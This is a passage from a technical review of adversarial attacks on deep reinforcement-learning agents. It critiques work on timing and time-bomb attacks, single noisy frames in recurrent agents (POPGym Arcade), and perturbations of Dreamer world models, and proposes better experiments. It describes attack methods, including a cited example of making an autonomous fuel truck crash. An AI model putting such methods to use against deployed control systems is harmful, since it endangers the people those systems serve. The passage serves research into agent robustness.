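The constructed T-maze agent, which sees its hint at step 0 and turns at step 70, shows how badly such rules could do against a recurrent policy. Treating its action scores as DQN values gives a preference $c$ of about 1.00 at every step from 0 to 69, and 0.58 at the junction. Lin and colleagues' rule therefore ranks step 0, the decisive step, no higher than the steps in the empty corridor. An attacker who tried step 0 anyway would look for a false hint that makes the agent turn immediately, find none within the limit, and conclude that the agent is safe at that step.

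Kos and Song's rule does worse. With a discount of 0.98, an accurate value estimate rises from 0.97 at the start to 4 at the junction. A high threshold therefore selects only steps near the junction, where a false hint has no effect, and step 0 would be the last step selected as the threshold is lowered. Sun and colleagues' forecast compares the results of different actions, but a false hint doesn't change the first 70 actions. A three-step forecast would also end long before the wrong turn.

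The antagonist is a partial exception. It is trained on the victim's total reward, which includes losses that come later, so it might learn by trial and error that perturbing an early observation lowers that total. But it still selects perturbations by the wrong action they cause at that moment.

All of these methods make sense for a memoryless agent, but against a recurrent one they can miss delayed effects, as the per-step test does. If they failed to harm an LSTM agent, that would therefore be weak evidence that the agent is robust.

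### The time-bomb attack

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, set a goal without this limitation. They wanted to perturb one observation and change an action at a chosen later step, which they called a *time-bomb attack*. Their example is an attacker who wants an autonomous truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, leaving time to get out of the way.

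Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's network or training and can only watch it play. From 500 recorded episodes, the attacker trains a *sequence-to-sequence model*, a network that turns one sequence into another. The model predicts the victim's next ten actions from its recent observations and actions and its current observation. For DQN agents, these predictions were 97% accurate in Pong, 83% in Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 82% in Space Invaders.

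The attacker then uses the model to find a change to the current observation that should alter a later action. The attacker perturbs only that observation, and the victim receives clean ones afterward. Zhao and colleagues trained the model on DQN agents but tested the attack on agents trained with two other algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in Pong and Space Invaders. For each delay, they averaged the success rate over 20 runs.

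When pixel changes were limited to 0.3, the attack worked better against A2C than against Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. When the limit was above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every agent in every game.

These limits are very large. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 is more than 40 times what Lin and colleagues allowed. At 0.5 or above, an attacker can turn any frame a uniform grey, leaving no trace of the original. The agent may still have had enough information to act well, since the frames before and after were clean and a Pong ball moves predictably. But the 70% figure applies to an agent that loses a frame or receives a completely different one, so it provides little evidence about subtle perturbations.

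The figure also needs to be compared with chance. Zhao and colleagues call it a "perturbation rate", which suggests that any change in the action at the chosen step counted as a success. Kos and Song note that Pong has six possible actions, and two runs that each chose among them uniformly and independently would differ at any given step 83% of the time. Real agents favor some actions, so the chance level is probably lower. Still, a perturbation that changes the course of play without targeting a particular step could score well at many delays. To show that the attacker controls the timing, one would have to compare the chosen step with its neighbors, or the crafted perturbation with a random one in the same frame.

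### What carried the delay

In the time-bomb result, the action changes long after the observation is clean again, but this delay is not clear evidence of a memory effect. Zhao and colleagues do not describe any of the victims as recurrent, and the LSTMs in the paper belong to the attacker's predictor. Their threat model also explicitly rules out tampering with the victim's memory.

They say the delay occurs because the perturbation sends the agent down a different path through the game, which later leads it to a different action. This is in effect the environment route. They add that the different path often does little harm to the score.

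If the victims used four stacked frames, as is usual for Atari agents, a corrupted frame could also have directly affected the next three actions. Most of the possible delays are too long for this direct effect, since the model predicts the current action and the next nine. Open-loop replay could test this explanation, because a victim with four stacked frames would return to its original actions from the fourth step after the corrupted frame, while a recurrent victim might not.

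The experiment therefore isolates a single perturbation, which few others do, but it measures a changed action rather than a failure and does not involve recurrent memory. The delay also has a practical limit. Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks became weaker as an episode went on, and suspect that the predictor was inaccurate in situations that never arose in undisturbed play. A time-bomb attacker has the same difficulty, since the attack works by sending the victim into unfamiliar situations.

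The design would still suit a recurrent victim well, because it doesn't require the current action to change. In a T-maze with a corridor of fewer than ten steps, the predictor could learn from ordinary play that the cue determines the turn. An attacker targeting the action at the junction would then choose to perturb the cue. This experiment would test whether the perturbation changes the later action through the agent's memory, and replay could confirm that it does.

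### Random noise as a baseline

Zhao and colleagues also ran a more conventional attack, perturbing every step after a short waiting period and measuring the score. They compared perturbations crafted by two standard methods against random noise of the same size. In Cartpole, the crafted perturbations changed the agent's actions more often than the noise did. But in all three games, random noise lowered the score about as much, and they argue that every study of this kind should include it as a baseline.

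Kos and Song had found nearly the opposite. Their crafted perturbations succeeded at sizes as small as 0.001, while random noise of up to 0.02 barely affected the agent. The most likely explanation is that Kos and Song calculated their perturbations from the victim's own network, whereas Zhao and colleagues had only a model that imitated the victim's choices.

Later results fit this explanation. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked the same Pong agents with and without inside knowledge. With access to the network, a standard one-step method cut a DQN agent's score from 19.8 to −20.3, close to the worst possible. When the attacker calculated the perturbations from a substitute agent, the score fell only to 18.4. In the published version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues accordingly limit their finding about noise to attackers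 without inside knowledge.

This comparison concerns noise at every step, so it doesn't show how much harm one randomly corrupted frame would do. It still affects how to read the single-step results, because Sun and colleagues' TORCS attacker chose both the worst moment and the worst steering error. An accidental fault, such as a dirty lens, could be far less likely to do the same damage. Estimating that likelihood would require applying random perturbations at random moments and measuring failure the same way.

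### Short bursts and attackers that use history

The ability to strike at any moment, however far apart, is a strong assumption, and Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider it often unrealistic. Their attack, SequΛ, is limited to a few consecutive steps. In simulated robot tasks with continuous control, it sharply reduced performance and did as much damage as attacks spread over separate moments. They also found situations in which striking at isolated key moments did not degrade performance enough.

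One possible reason is that some agents recover between isolated errors. A running robot may regain its balance within a few steps of a bad one, but several bad steps in a row leave it no time to recover. Sun and colleagues' counts are compatible with this idea, since their attack needed only one perturbed step for the one-legged Hopper but five for HalfCheetah. The explanation is speculative, but it matters for studies of single observations because an agent that survives one perturbed frame at its most critical moment may still fail after three.

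Bursts are also closer to ordinary faults, since glare or a loose cable rarely affects exactly one frame. They would make errors harder to trace in a recurrent agent, because each bad frame can alter the hidden state again before the effect of the previous one has faded. An experimenter would have to measure persistence time from the end of the burst and compare bursts of different lengths to see whether the effects add up.

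Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, perturb every step rather than a chosen few, but concentrate on the parts of the observation that matter most. In their example, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal and avoid hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over all its readings only made it wander a little, while one of the same total size, concentrated on the readings from the front, made it miss the goal.

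Their method, STAR, learns where to concentrate its perturbations and tries to push the victim into a wider range of states. In tests on two simulated four-legged robots, STAR reduced the reward by 33.9% on one and 45.4% on the other, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the next best method. Random noise reduced it by about 1.5% on both. These attackers had full access to the victim's network, so the large gap between crafted and random perturbations again matches what Kos and Song found.

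The agents attacked in these tests were networks without recurrence, but the harm still took time to appear. In the motion sequences that Zhang, Duan and colleagues show, one robot walked almost normally under attack for about 1.5 seconds, or 150 control steps, before it lost its balance. The other began to stumble at about 1.2 seconds. Because the attack never stopped, this delay does not measure how long an attack's effects last, but it is another case of an agent without memory failing late.

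The attack by He and colleagues also perturbs every step. It uses a transformer that bases each perturbation on earlier observations, actions and perturbations over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. In the game Breakout, it reduced a DQN agent's score from about 356 points to 6.6. Attacking every frame with the standard one-step method reduced the score to 34, and He and colleagues' versions of the two timing methods from 2017 reduced it to 31 (Kos and Song) and 58 (Lin and colleagues).

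In this experiment, the attacker used a long history, but the Atari victims chose their actions from only the last four frames, as Lin and colleagues' agents did in 2017. The improvement therefore shows that an attacker gains from coordinating perturbations over time, even when the victim retains hardly any of them. The experiment did not test how much more an attacker could achieve against an agent whose own memory carries each perturbation forward.

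## One noisy frame in POPGym Arcade

*POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a single corrupted observation on agents known to have a recurrent memory, which none of the attacks on game-playing agents did. In its open-loop replays, one noisy frame could still change the chosen action 100 steps later.

*Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, expands the 2025 version with more games and more kinds of memory. It uses the term "contamination" for what the earlier version called "poisoning". This work is the most direct evidence so far on single observations. However, the 100-step result comes from a linear recurrent network, which is neither an LSTM nor a GRU, and a replayed recording cannot show whether the agent would have lost the game.

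### Games in pairs

POPGym Arcade contains ten simple games, including versions of Breakout, Tetris and Minesweeper. Each game has a fully observable and a partially observable twin, with the same rules, rewards, buttons and picture format. Every frame of the fully observable twin shows everything the agent needs to choose well, while the partially observable twin leaves out some of that information.

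In the pole-balancing game CartPole, for example, the full picture shows the cart, the pole and two arrows for their speeds. In the partial version, the cart and pole disappear after the first frame and only the arrows remain, so the agent must work out the positions by adding up the speeds. The partial version of Navigator shows where the treasure and the explosives are only in the first frame, like the cue in a T-maze.

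Comparing a game's twin versions can separate a bad memory from other faults. On the hardest level of Navigator, a transformer agent scored −0.49 in the partial version, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same kind of agent also scored −0.49 with the whole map in view, where an agent without memory scored 0.94. The transformer had evidently failed to learn the game at all, rather than forgotten what it had seen.

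Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of memory, plus a memoryless network for comparison, and trained each combination of agent and game with five random seeds. The seven were:

- the GRU;
- the MinGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates depend only on the current input;
- the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), a state-space model that has no gates;
- the transformer, which looks back over stored past inputs;
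- the linear transformer, which adds all past inputs into one matrix;
- the Gated Delta Network, which also stores a matrix but can overwrite parts of it;
- Test-Time Training, whose memory is a small set of weights that keep learning during play.

Most of the agents were trained with PQN, which, like DQN, learns a value for each action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. An image encoder turns each frame into 512 numbers, which go into the memory together with the agent's previous action. The memory's output then goes to the layers that compute the action values.

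A *skip connection* also carries the encoded frame around the memory to those later layers, so an agent that doesn't need its memory can learn to ignore it. The design therefore did not force the agents to depend on old frames.

### Recall density

To find out which frames a decision depends on, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the agent's values at step $n$ would move if an earlier frame changed very slightly:

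$$z(t) = \sum_{a} \left\| \nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a) \right\|_1, \qquad \delta(t) = \frac{z(t)}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} z(i)}.$$

Here $Q_n(a)$ is the value of action $a$ at step $n$. The gradient $\nabla_{o_t} Q_n(a)$ gives the sensitivity of that value to each pixel of frame $o_t$, and the bars denote the sum of the magnitudes of those sensitivities. Dividing by the total over all frames gives each frame's share. The *recall density* is the average of these shares over many games, with each game's length rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For agents that output action probabilities, the probabilities replace the values.

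In a small constructed example of the calculation, each observation is a single number. The memory starts empty, and at each step it keeps half of its old content and adds the new observation, so $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + o_t$. After three observations, it holds $0.25\,o_0 + 0.5\,o_1 + o_2$. The value of "left" is $2h_t$ and that of "right" is $-h_t$.

| Step | Effect on the memory | Effect on "left" and "right" | $z(t)$ | Share |
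|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 and −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 and −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 2 (current) | 1 | 2 and −1 | 3 | 0.57 |

The two old observations together account for 43% of the recall density. If the memory kept 90% of its content at each step, the shares would be 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, nearly even. An agent that used only the current observation would have shares of 0, 0 and 1.

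In the partially observable version of Navigator, the first frame should have a large share because it holds the map. A large share for an old frame is suspicious only in the fully observable version.

Recall density also has two limitations. It measures shares, so it is the same whether old frames can change the values a lot or hardly at all. It also uses gradients, so it covers only very small changes. The two-valued memory cell from the T-maze section, $c_t = \tanh(2c_{t-1})$, illustrates the second problem. Once the cell has settled at +0.96, a tiny change shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, and almost nothing is left after ten steps. The original cue would therefore look irrelevant by recall density, although the opposite cue would have left the cell at −0.96 and turned the agent the other way. An experiment that actually changes a frame is a stronger test.

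### Value smearing

In a fully observable game, the current frame is enough to estimate the value, so nearly all the recall density could be at the end. In their 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues divided each game into thirds and found the density spread over all three, even in CartPole. The MinGRU in CartPole relied least on past frames, but about half of its density still fell on old frames with no useful information. They call this *value smearing*, because the agent spreads credit for its expected return over irrelevant history. The project page for *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* shows smearing in both an LRU and a GRU.

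Ordinary scores don't reveal the problem. In 2025, the LRU agent scored 0.97 on the hardest fully observable CartPole, and the memoryless agent scored 0.95. On the partially observable version, the LRU agent scored 0.95 and the memoryless agent only 0.31, so by the usual standard the LRU was an excellent memory for this game.

Agents probably keep smearing because training gives them little reason to stop. In undisturbed play, the cart and pole in CartPole move smoothly, so an earlier frame predicts the current one well. An agent that mixes old frames into its estimate can therefore be about as accurate as one that uses only the current frame. The project page describes smearing as a sign that agents memorise noise, but the gradients alone do not establish that. They show only that values respond to old frames, not what information the agent takes from them. Depending on old frames is a risk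 in either case, because an old frame may be wrong.

### Noise in one frame

For the contamination test, Wang and colleagues recorded a trained LRU agent playing CartPole. They then added random noise to one early frame and replayed the recording with the same actions, so any later difference in the agent's output came through its memory.

The noisy frame changed the agent's later values considerably, often by enough to change which action had the highest value. In longer replays, the chosen action still differed 50 and 100 steps after the noise. The persistence time was therefore at least 100 steps, and it could be longer because the replays ended there.

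The corrupted frame in this experiment is closer to a burst of static on a camera feed than to a subtle attack. Wang and colleagues drew the noise for each pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. Unless the software clips the result, over 60% of the corrupted values fall outside that range. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, capped the perturbations in their Atari attacks at 1/255.

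Even so, the agent usually had enough information to act well. In the fully observable version, the next clean frame shows the whole situation again, so the noisy frame should not matter one step later, let alone 100. In the partial version, the agent loses one reading of the speed arrows, but the readings just before and after it are nearly the same. The exception is the first frame of the partial version, the only one that shows the cart and pole, and without it even an ideal agent might choose differently. In the other cases, the lasting change comes from a weakness the agent learned in training.

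### Real frames in the wrong order

The noise result has a second possible explanation. The image encoder had never processed static, and it may have produced features far larger than any in training. The problem would then be in the encoder, and a memory that stored ordinary features might recover quickly.

Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the opening frames of a recording instead of adding noise. The encoder processes each frame separately, so it produces the same features in a different order, and only the memory receives unusual input. The shuffled opening still disturbed the agent's later outputs, so such disturbances can occur without the encoder producing unusual features.

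The encoder may still have contributed to the noise result. Extreme features from the encoder would disturb the memory more, and a larger disturbance takes longer to fade. The shuffle test supports the explanation for the noise result, but it changes several observations at once, so it does not measure the effect of a single bad frame. Its evidence is strongest in fully observable games, where the order of past frames does not affect the best action. In partially observable games, the order can carry information, so a changed action may be a sensible response.

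### Why the kind of memory matters

The 50- and 100-step results are for the LRU, whose memory follows the rule

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the encoded frame with the previous action, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed after training. Suppose a noisy frame changes the input by $\Delta x$. If all later inputs are the same in both runs, the difference between the two memories $k$ steps later is exactly $A^k B\,\Delta x$. The later frames do not appear in this formula. Nothing the agent sees afterward can make it forget the error any faster.

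As with a forget gate, a memory entry that keeps 95.5% of its content at each step still holds 1% of a disturbance after 100 steps. A frame of static may cause an initial disturbance so large that even 1% of it outweighs the difference in value between two actions.

A disturbance affects other memories differently. The table follows from the update rules that Wang and colleagues give for the seven models. It describes one layer of memory, with identical inputs after the bad frame.

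| Memory | What happens to a disturbance |
|---|---|
| LRU | Changes by the same fixed rule at every step, whatever the agent sees |
| MinGRU | Shrinks at a rate set by each new frame, which can erase it at once |
| GRU | Shrinks as in the MinGRU, but the disturbed memory also alters the gates |
| Linear transformer | Stays at full size, but counts for less as more frames are added |
| Gated Delta Network | Shrinks only in the parts of the memory that later frames overwrite |
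| Test-Time Training | Stays in the learned weights until later updates correct it |
| Transformer | Stays until the bad frame leaves the stored window |

The GRU is the hardest of these to predict. A new frame can open its update gate and replace the corrupted content, which an LRU can't do. But the gate's setting also depends on the corrupted content, so a disturbance could keep the gate shut and persist. An LSTM's forget gate similarly depends on the network's previous output. The 100-step figure therefore may not apply to either network.

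A GRU does appear in a test with agents trained by PPO, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. This test is a useful check on the main result because PPO agents use their value estimates differently. A PQN agent chooses actions by comparing values, so any smearing in the values directly affects its behaviour. In the PPO agents, the policy and the value estimate come from separate networks, each with its own memory, so a changed action must come from the policy's memory rather than from a disturbed value estimate. The PPO test doesn't provide a 50- or 100-step figure for the GRU, and Wang and colleagues didn't test an LSTM.

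### From a changed action to a lost game

A different choice of button in a replay is weak evidence of failure. When the pole is upright and almost still, pushing left and pushing right are about equally good, so a small disturbance can reverse the agent's ranking of them without hurting its performance. CartPole also needs only two kinds of push, while all the games share the same five buttons, so some buttons may do the same thing in CartPole and a different choice might not change the push.

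Replay also gives the agent no chance to correct itself, so a changed action at step 100 doesn't show whether the pole would fall in real play. The agent might see the pole tilt and push back, or its corrupted memory might make it push the wrong way until the pole fell.

A closed-loop run would settle this, and the simulator is fast enough for a large one. According to the project page, it can produce more than 10 million frames per second on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, it would take about a second to simulate 10,000 pairs of clean and disturbed games of 500 steps each, although running the agents' networks would take longer.

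The choice of noise limits how far the result generalizes. An attacker who crafted the pixels, as Kos and Song did, might cause lasting changes with a much smaller perturbation. But most accidental faults are milder than static over the whole frame, and a smear on the lens might have no lasting effect. Repeating the replay with progressively weaker noise would show how strong the noise must be for the effect to last.

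In 2025, Wang and colleagues called the noise test "just a proof of concept, not a rigorous analysis" and noted that harder problems, with more complex observations, might behave differently. They lacked the computing power to tune each memory separately, so they chose one set of training parameters for all the PQN agents after trying out the memoryless network, the MinGRU, the LRU and the linear transformer. The GRU was not part of that search, so a difference between it and the LRU could partly reflect the tuning.

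### An independent measure that includes the LSTM

*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) presents a similar measure, developed independently of the contamination experiments, and applies it to LSTM and GRU agents. Like recall density, the measure uses gradients to find how strongly each past observation affects the agent's output. It then averages how many steps back the observations are, weighting each by the strength of its influence.

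They trained the agents with PPO on versions of CartPole that supply a few numbers instead of a picture.

| CartPole version | GRU: average look-back | LSTM: average look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | 1.9 steps | 9.6 steps |
| Positions hidden | 4.4 steps | 13.7 steps |
| Positions hidden, noisy readings | 9.8 steps | 15.3 steps |

Both networks played the fully observable version well, with normalised returns of 0.998 for the GRU and 0.960 for the LSTM, but the LSTM depended on a much longer history than the task required. This is the same pattern as value smearing, except that it appears in the chosen actions rather than the values. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues add that value estimates often depend on older observations than the policy does. If so, an agent that acts on its values, as the PQN agents do, may be more susceptible to an old error than one with a separate policy.

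The numbers are better for comparing networks than for estimating how long a frame's influence lasts. The measure averages a frame's influence over all later steps in a window, but counts the frame's age from the end of the window. An agent that used only the previous observation would therefore score about 5.4 in a 20-step window, instead of 1. The GRU's figure for the fully observable game is also uncertain, with a standard deviation as large as the average.

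Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues consider a long look-back on easy tasks potentially "unnecessary yet harmless". The LSTM's long history did little harm in clean games, but the contamination experiments suggest why it might do more once an observation is corrupted. By this reasoning, a corrupted observation should disturb an LSTM playing CartPole for longer than it would a GRU. Neither group has tested that prediction, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mention perturbation checks only as future work. Li and colleagues, however, found evidence against it: the memories of trained recurrent policies settle into regular cycles, which might draw a disturbed memory back.

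### Limiting how far back an agent can look

Wang and colleagues suggest that agents with a limited window, such as those using a frame stack or a transformer, may be harder to contaminate because they eventually discard the bad frame. In a transformer with several layers, the frame's effect can last longer than one window, because the second layer may store results that the first layer computed from the bad frame, and those results remain after the frame is gone.

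They also warn against an obvious remedy, penalizing large weights during training. They argue that the penalty could push a MinGRU's gate weights toward zero and make the network keep observations for longer. Whether it does depends on how the gate behaved before the penalty. A gate with all its weights at zero is half open and replaces half the memory at every step. That would lengthen the memory of a unit that used to overwrite everything at once, but greatly shorten that of a unit that used to hold its content for 100 steps. They consider recurrent dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the memory during training, more promising.

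A recurrent agent can also have a strict limit on how far back its memory reaches. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded the memory at every step and rebuilt it from only a window of the most recent observations, so a corrupted observation couldn't affect the memory after leaving the window. They tried this on agents with Long Expressive Memory, another type of recurrent network, and set the window slightly longer than the average look-back they had measured.

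Rebuilding memory from only the most recent observations raised the agents' scores when the window was long enough. In CartPole with hidden positions and noisy readings, a window of about 14 steps raised the normalised score from 0.47 to 0.95. In a task that required repeating an observation from ten steps earlier, a window of about 18 steps raised it from 0.56 to 0.98, while half that window cut it to 0.05. The gains may be partly artificial, since the lower scores come from the end of training and the higher ones from separate evaluations. But the drop to 0.05 shows how much too short a window can hurt performance. An agent that rebuilt its memory from the last 14 observations would forget a cue at the start of a 70-step corridor before reaching the end, whether the cue was true or false.

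## Early and intermittent attacks on Dreamer agents

Dreamer agents, which act from camera images, can correct old errors without rebuilding their memory from a short window of observations. They use their memory to predict the current situation and correct the prediction with each new frame. Clean frames can therefore repair the damage from a false one, as long as they show the information that the false frame corrupted.

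Two studies from 2026 attacked Dreamer agents and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. One concluded that early errors stay in the agent's memory and cause harm later, and the other that the memory dilutes isolated errors. Both measured losses of reward in closed-loop runs, but they perturbed many frames per episode, so neither directly measured the effect of perturbing a single frame.

### A memory that each frame corrects

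A Dreamer agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, and trains its policy on imagined runs inside that model. Once trained, the agent is a recurrent policy, because its policy network takes the memory as input and outputs an action without searching through possible futures.

The memory is a *recurrent state-space model*, or RSSM, and has two parts. The deterministic part $d_t$ comes from a recurrent network, which, according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), is typically a GRU or an LSTM. The stochastic part $y_t$ is a random draw from a distribution that expresses the agent's uncertainty about the current situation. The hidden state here means both parts. (Most papers write $h$ for the deterministic part and $z$ for the stochastic one.) For DreamerV3, a widely used version, *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation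 for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) gives the first two of these steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_t &= f(d_{t-1},\, y_{t-1},\, a_{t-1})\\
y_t &\sim q(\,\cdot \mid d_t,\, o_t)\\
a_t &\sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid d_t,\, y_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The model also learns a distribution $p(\,\cdot \mid d_t)$, the *prior*, which predicts $y_t$ without the new frame. The distribution $q$, which uses the frame, is the *posterior*. Training pulls the two towards each other, so the deterministic part learns to predict what the next frame will show. The agent uses the posterior when it acts, which lets the frame correct the prediction. The network also learns how much weight to give the frame.

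Suppose that only the frame at step $k$ is false.

1. At step $k$, $d_k$ is still clean, because it depends only on earlier steps. The false frame changes $y_k$, and possibly the action.
2. At step $k+1$, the recurrent network combines $y_k$ and $a_k$ into $d_{k+1}$, so the error reaches the deterministic part one step late. The new frame is clean, but the posterior interprets it together with a wrong $d_{k+1}$.
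3. At step $k+2$, the deterministic part builds on a better $y_{k+1}$ and on the wrong $d_{k+1}$. From here on, the error shrinks if the clean frames outweigh the old content.

The recurrent network in a Dreamer agent never receives the frame directly. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on four world models. The first, meant to shift the model's estimate of the current state, worked on all four. The second, meant to distort the model's prediction of how that state would change, worked on all except R2-Dreamer, a Dreamer variant whose predictor gets no direct input from the observation.

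In a small constructed example of the correction, an object stands still at position 0. The memory predicts that the object will stay at its last estimated position, then moves that estimate a fraction $K$ of the way towards the position in the new frame. One false frame shows the object at position 1, and all later frames are clean.

| Error in the estimate | $K = 0.8$ | $K = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
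| After the false frame | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After 1 clean frame | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| After 2 clean frames | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| After 5 clean frames | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| After 10 clean frames | almost 0 | 0.02 |

The false frame causes a large error that soon disappears when $K$ is high, and a smaller error that lasts longer when $K$ is low. The errors sum to 1 over all steps in both cases, so this memory can reduce the initial error only by making it last longer. A trained posterior could do better, for example by learning to ignore a frame in which a stationary object has suddenly jumped.

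Correction also requires later frames that contain the relevant information, and the frames in a T-maze corridor don't contain it. Recovery is easier in most of the tasks in the two 2026 studies, because a single image of simulated walking or balancing shows nearly everything except speeds.

### Five attacks on four agents

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) tested four Dreamer agents: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. All four have the same kind of memory and differ mainly in how training shapes the features they extract from images. They were tested on ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and ten balancing, reaching and walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). Each result is an average over 20 evaluation runs with different random seeds. The seeds vary the episode, so they don't show how much separately trained agents would differ.

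The attacker had full access to the networks and could change every pixel by up to a set limit. Each attack altered the current frame with one of five aims:

- *policy divergence*: move the action probabilities away from their clean values;
- *policy entropy*: make the choice of action more random;
- *value suppression*: lower the agent's estimate of future reward;
- *latent drift*: move both parts of the memory away from their clean values;
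- *dynamics consistency*: widen the gap between the prior and the posterior.

When every frame was attacked, value suppression did the most harm in 32 of the 80 agent-task combinations, policy entropy in 28, and policy divergence in 12. Latent drift and dynamics consistency, the two attacks that target the agent's memory, did the most harm in only four each.

This ranking is only weak evidence that the memory matters little. The latent-drift attack maximises the change in memory, whether or not that change is harmful. If the agents follow the standard order of updates, the current frame also can't affect $d_t$, so the attacker is optimising only the change in $y_t$. And because a trained Dreamer policy doesn't use the value estimate when it acts, value suppression can hurt performance only by also changing features that the policy shares with the value estimate.

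### Early, late and every few frames

For the timing experiments, Zhang, Tan and colleagues used four of the DMC tasks and attacked either all frames, the first half of the episode, the second half, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. They measured the score at perturbation limits from 0 to 0.12, averaged it over that range and divided by 1,000, the highest possible score. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a limit of 0.12 is about 30 brightness levels.

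An average of 1 would mean a perfect score at every limit. The unattacked score counts for a sixth of the average, so a competent agent's average can't fall to 0. The table gives the averages for two agents. Unlike the published averages, these leave out random noise.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer: average of five attacks | R2-Dreamer: latent drift | Dreamer-InfoNCE: average of five attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE: latent drift |
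|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.440 | 0.464 |
| First half | 0.712 | 0.720 | 0.637 | 0.646 |
| Second half | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Every second | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.694 | 0.698 |
| Every fourth | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| Every sixth | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.933 |

Random noise of the same size did little damage. Even on every frame, it left R2-Dreamer at 0.912 and Dreamer-InfoNCE at 0.872.

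In both agents, each of the five attacks did more harm in the first half than in the second. The dynamics-consistency attack also did more harm early to the other two agents, with values of 0.748 early and 0.802 late for Dreamer, and 0.703 early and 0.783 late for Dreamer-Pro.

Attacking every second frame perturbs as many frames as attacking half the episode, and it did an amount of harm between that of the early and late attacks. Most of the harm disappeared with longer gaps between attacked frames. R2-Dreamer's score without any attack must have been about 0.96, judging by its score under the sparsest random noise. Relative to that baseline, it lost about 0.45 when every frame was attacked, 0.22 when every second frame was attacked, and only 0.03 when every fourth frame was attacked.

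### Does the memory carry the damage?

Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute these patterns to the agent's memory. They think an early attack corrupts the memory before the agent has formed a stable estimate of its situation, and that this corruption still influences decisions after the attack stops. The memory doesn't fully recover between attacks when only every other frame is clean, but it mostly recovers after three or five clean frames in a row.

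This is plausible, but an agent with no memory could produce the same patterns. For example, suppose a memoryless robot earns one point for each step it stands, over 1,000 steps. It starts upright, falls as soon as an attack begins, can't get up until the attack ends, and then needs 100 steps to stand. The robot scores 500 if the attack covers the second half, but only 400 if it covers the first half, because it spends another 100 steps getting up.

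On the table's scale, that is a difference of 0.10. The measured differences between early and late attacks were 0.07 for R2-Dreamer and 0.13 for Dreamer-InfoNCE. An early attack leaves the body in a bad position with half the episode remaining. A late attack first has to undo a good position, and a ball already in the cup, for example, may stay there through several bad actions. The episode then ends before the agent can lose more reward.

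The body's inertia could also explain why sparse attacks had so little effect. One wrong push in four hardly moves a heavy limb if the next three are right. The results for every second, fourth and sixth frame therefore show how often the attacker has to act, but not whether the clean frames correct the agent's memory or only let it correct its movements.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues support their reading with a formula for small perturbations. For a single false frame at step $k$, it reduces to

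$$\Delta a_t \approx J\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k\,\delta_k.$$

$B_k$ converts the change in the frame, $\delta_k$, into a change in the memory. Each $A$ gives the effect of one further step on that change, and $J$ converts the resulting memory change into a change in the action. In the example with the stationary object, every $A$ equals $1-K$. The formula correctly describes how an error could travel through memory, but it treats the later observations as fixed, as in open-loop replay. The scores come from closed-loop runs. The benchmark also doesn't measure the $A$ terms, so the formula doesn't show how much of the lost score came through memory.

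They also describe an attack on every frame as a compounding process, but the scores show little sign of compounding. R2-Dreamer's score fell by about 0.25 under the early attack and 0.18 under the late one, a total of 0.43, and by 0.45 when the attack covered both halves. If early damage had made the agent much more vulnerable later, the full attack should have lowered the score by clearly more than the two halves combined, although the lower limit on scores may hide some of that effect.

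The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise notes that ARB4WM does not establish how much of the damage is due to a corrupted state. Zhang, Tan and colleagues use the score under a first-half attack as a stand-in for recovery, but that score also reflects the reward lost during the attack. Counting only the reward earned after the attack stops would measure recovery itself, and could give part of the answer from the same runs.

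One more step would separate the effect of the agent's corrupted memory from the effect of its body's position. The simulator produces the true frame even when the agent receives a false one. An experimenter could feed the true frames, along with the agent's actual actions, to a second copy of the memory, and switch the agent to this copy when the attack ends. The body would be in the same bad position, but the memory would contain no false frames. Any improvement over the ordinary attacked run would measure the harm caused by the corrupted memory.

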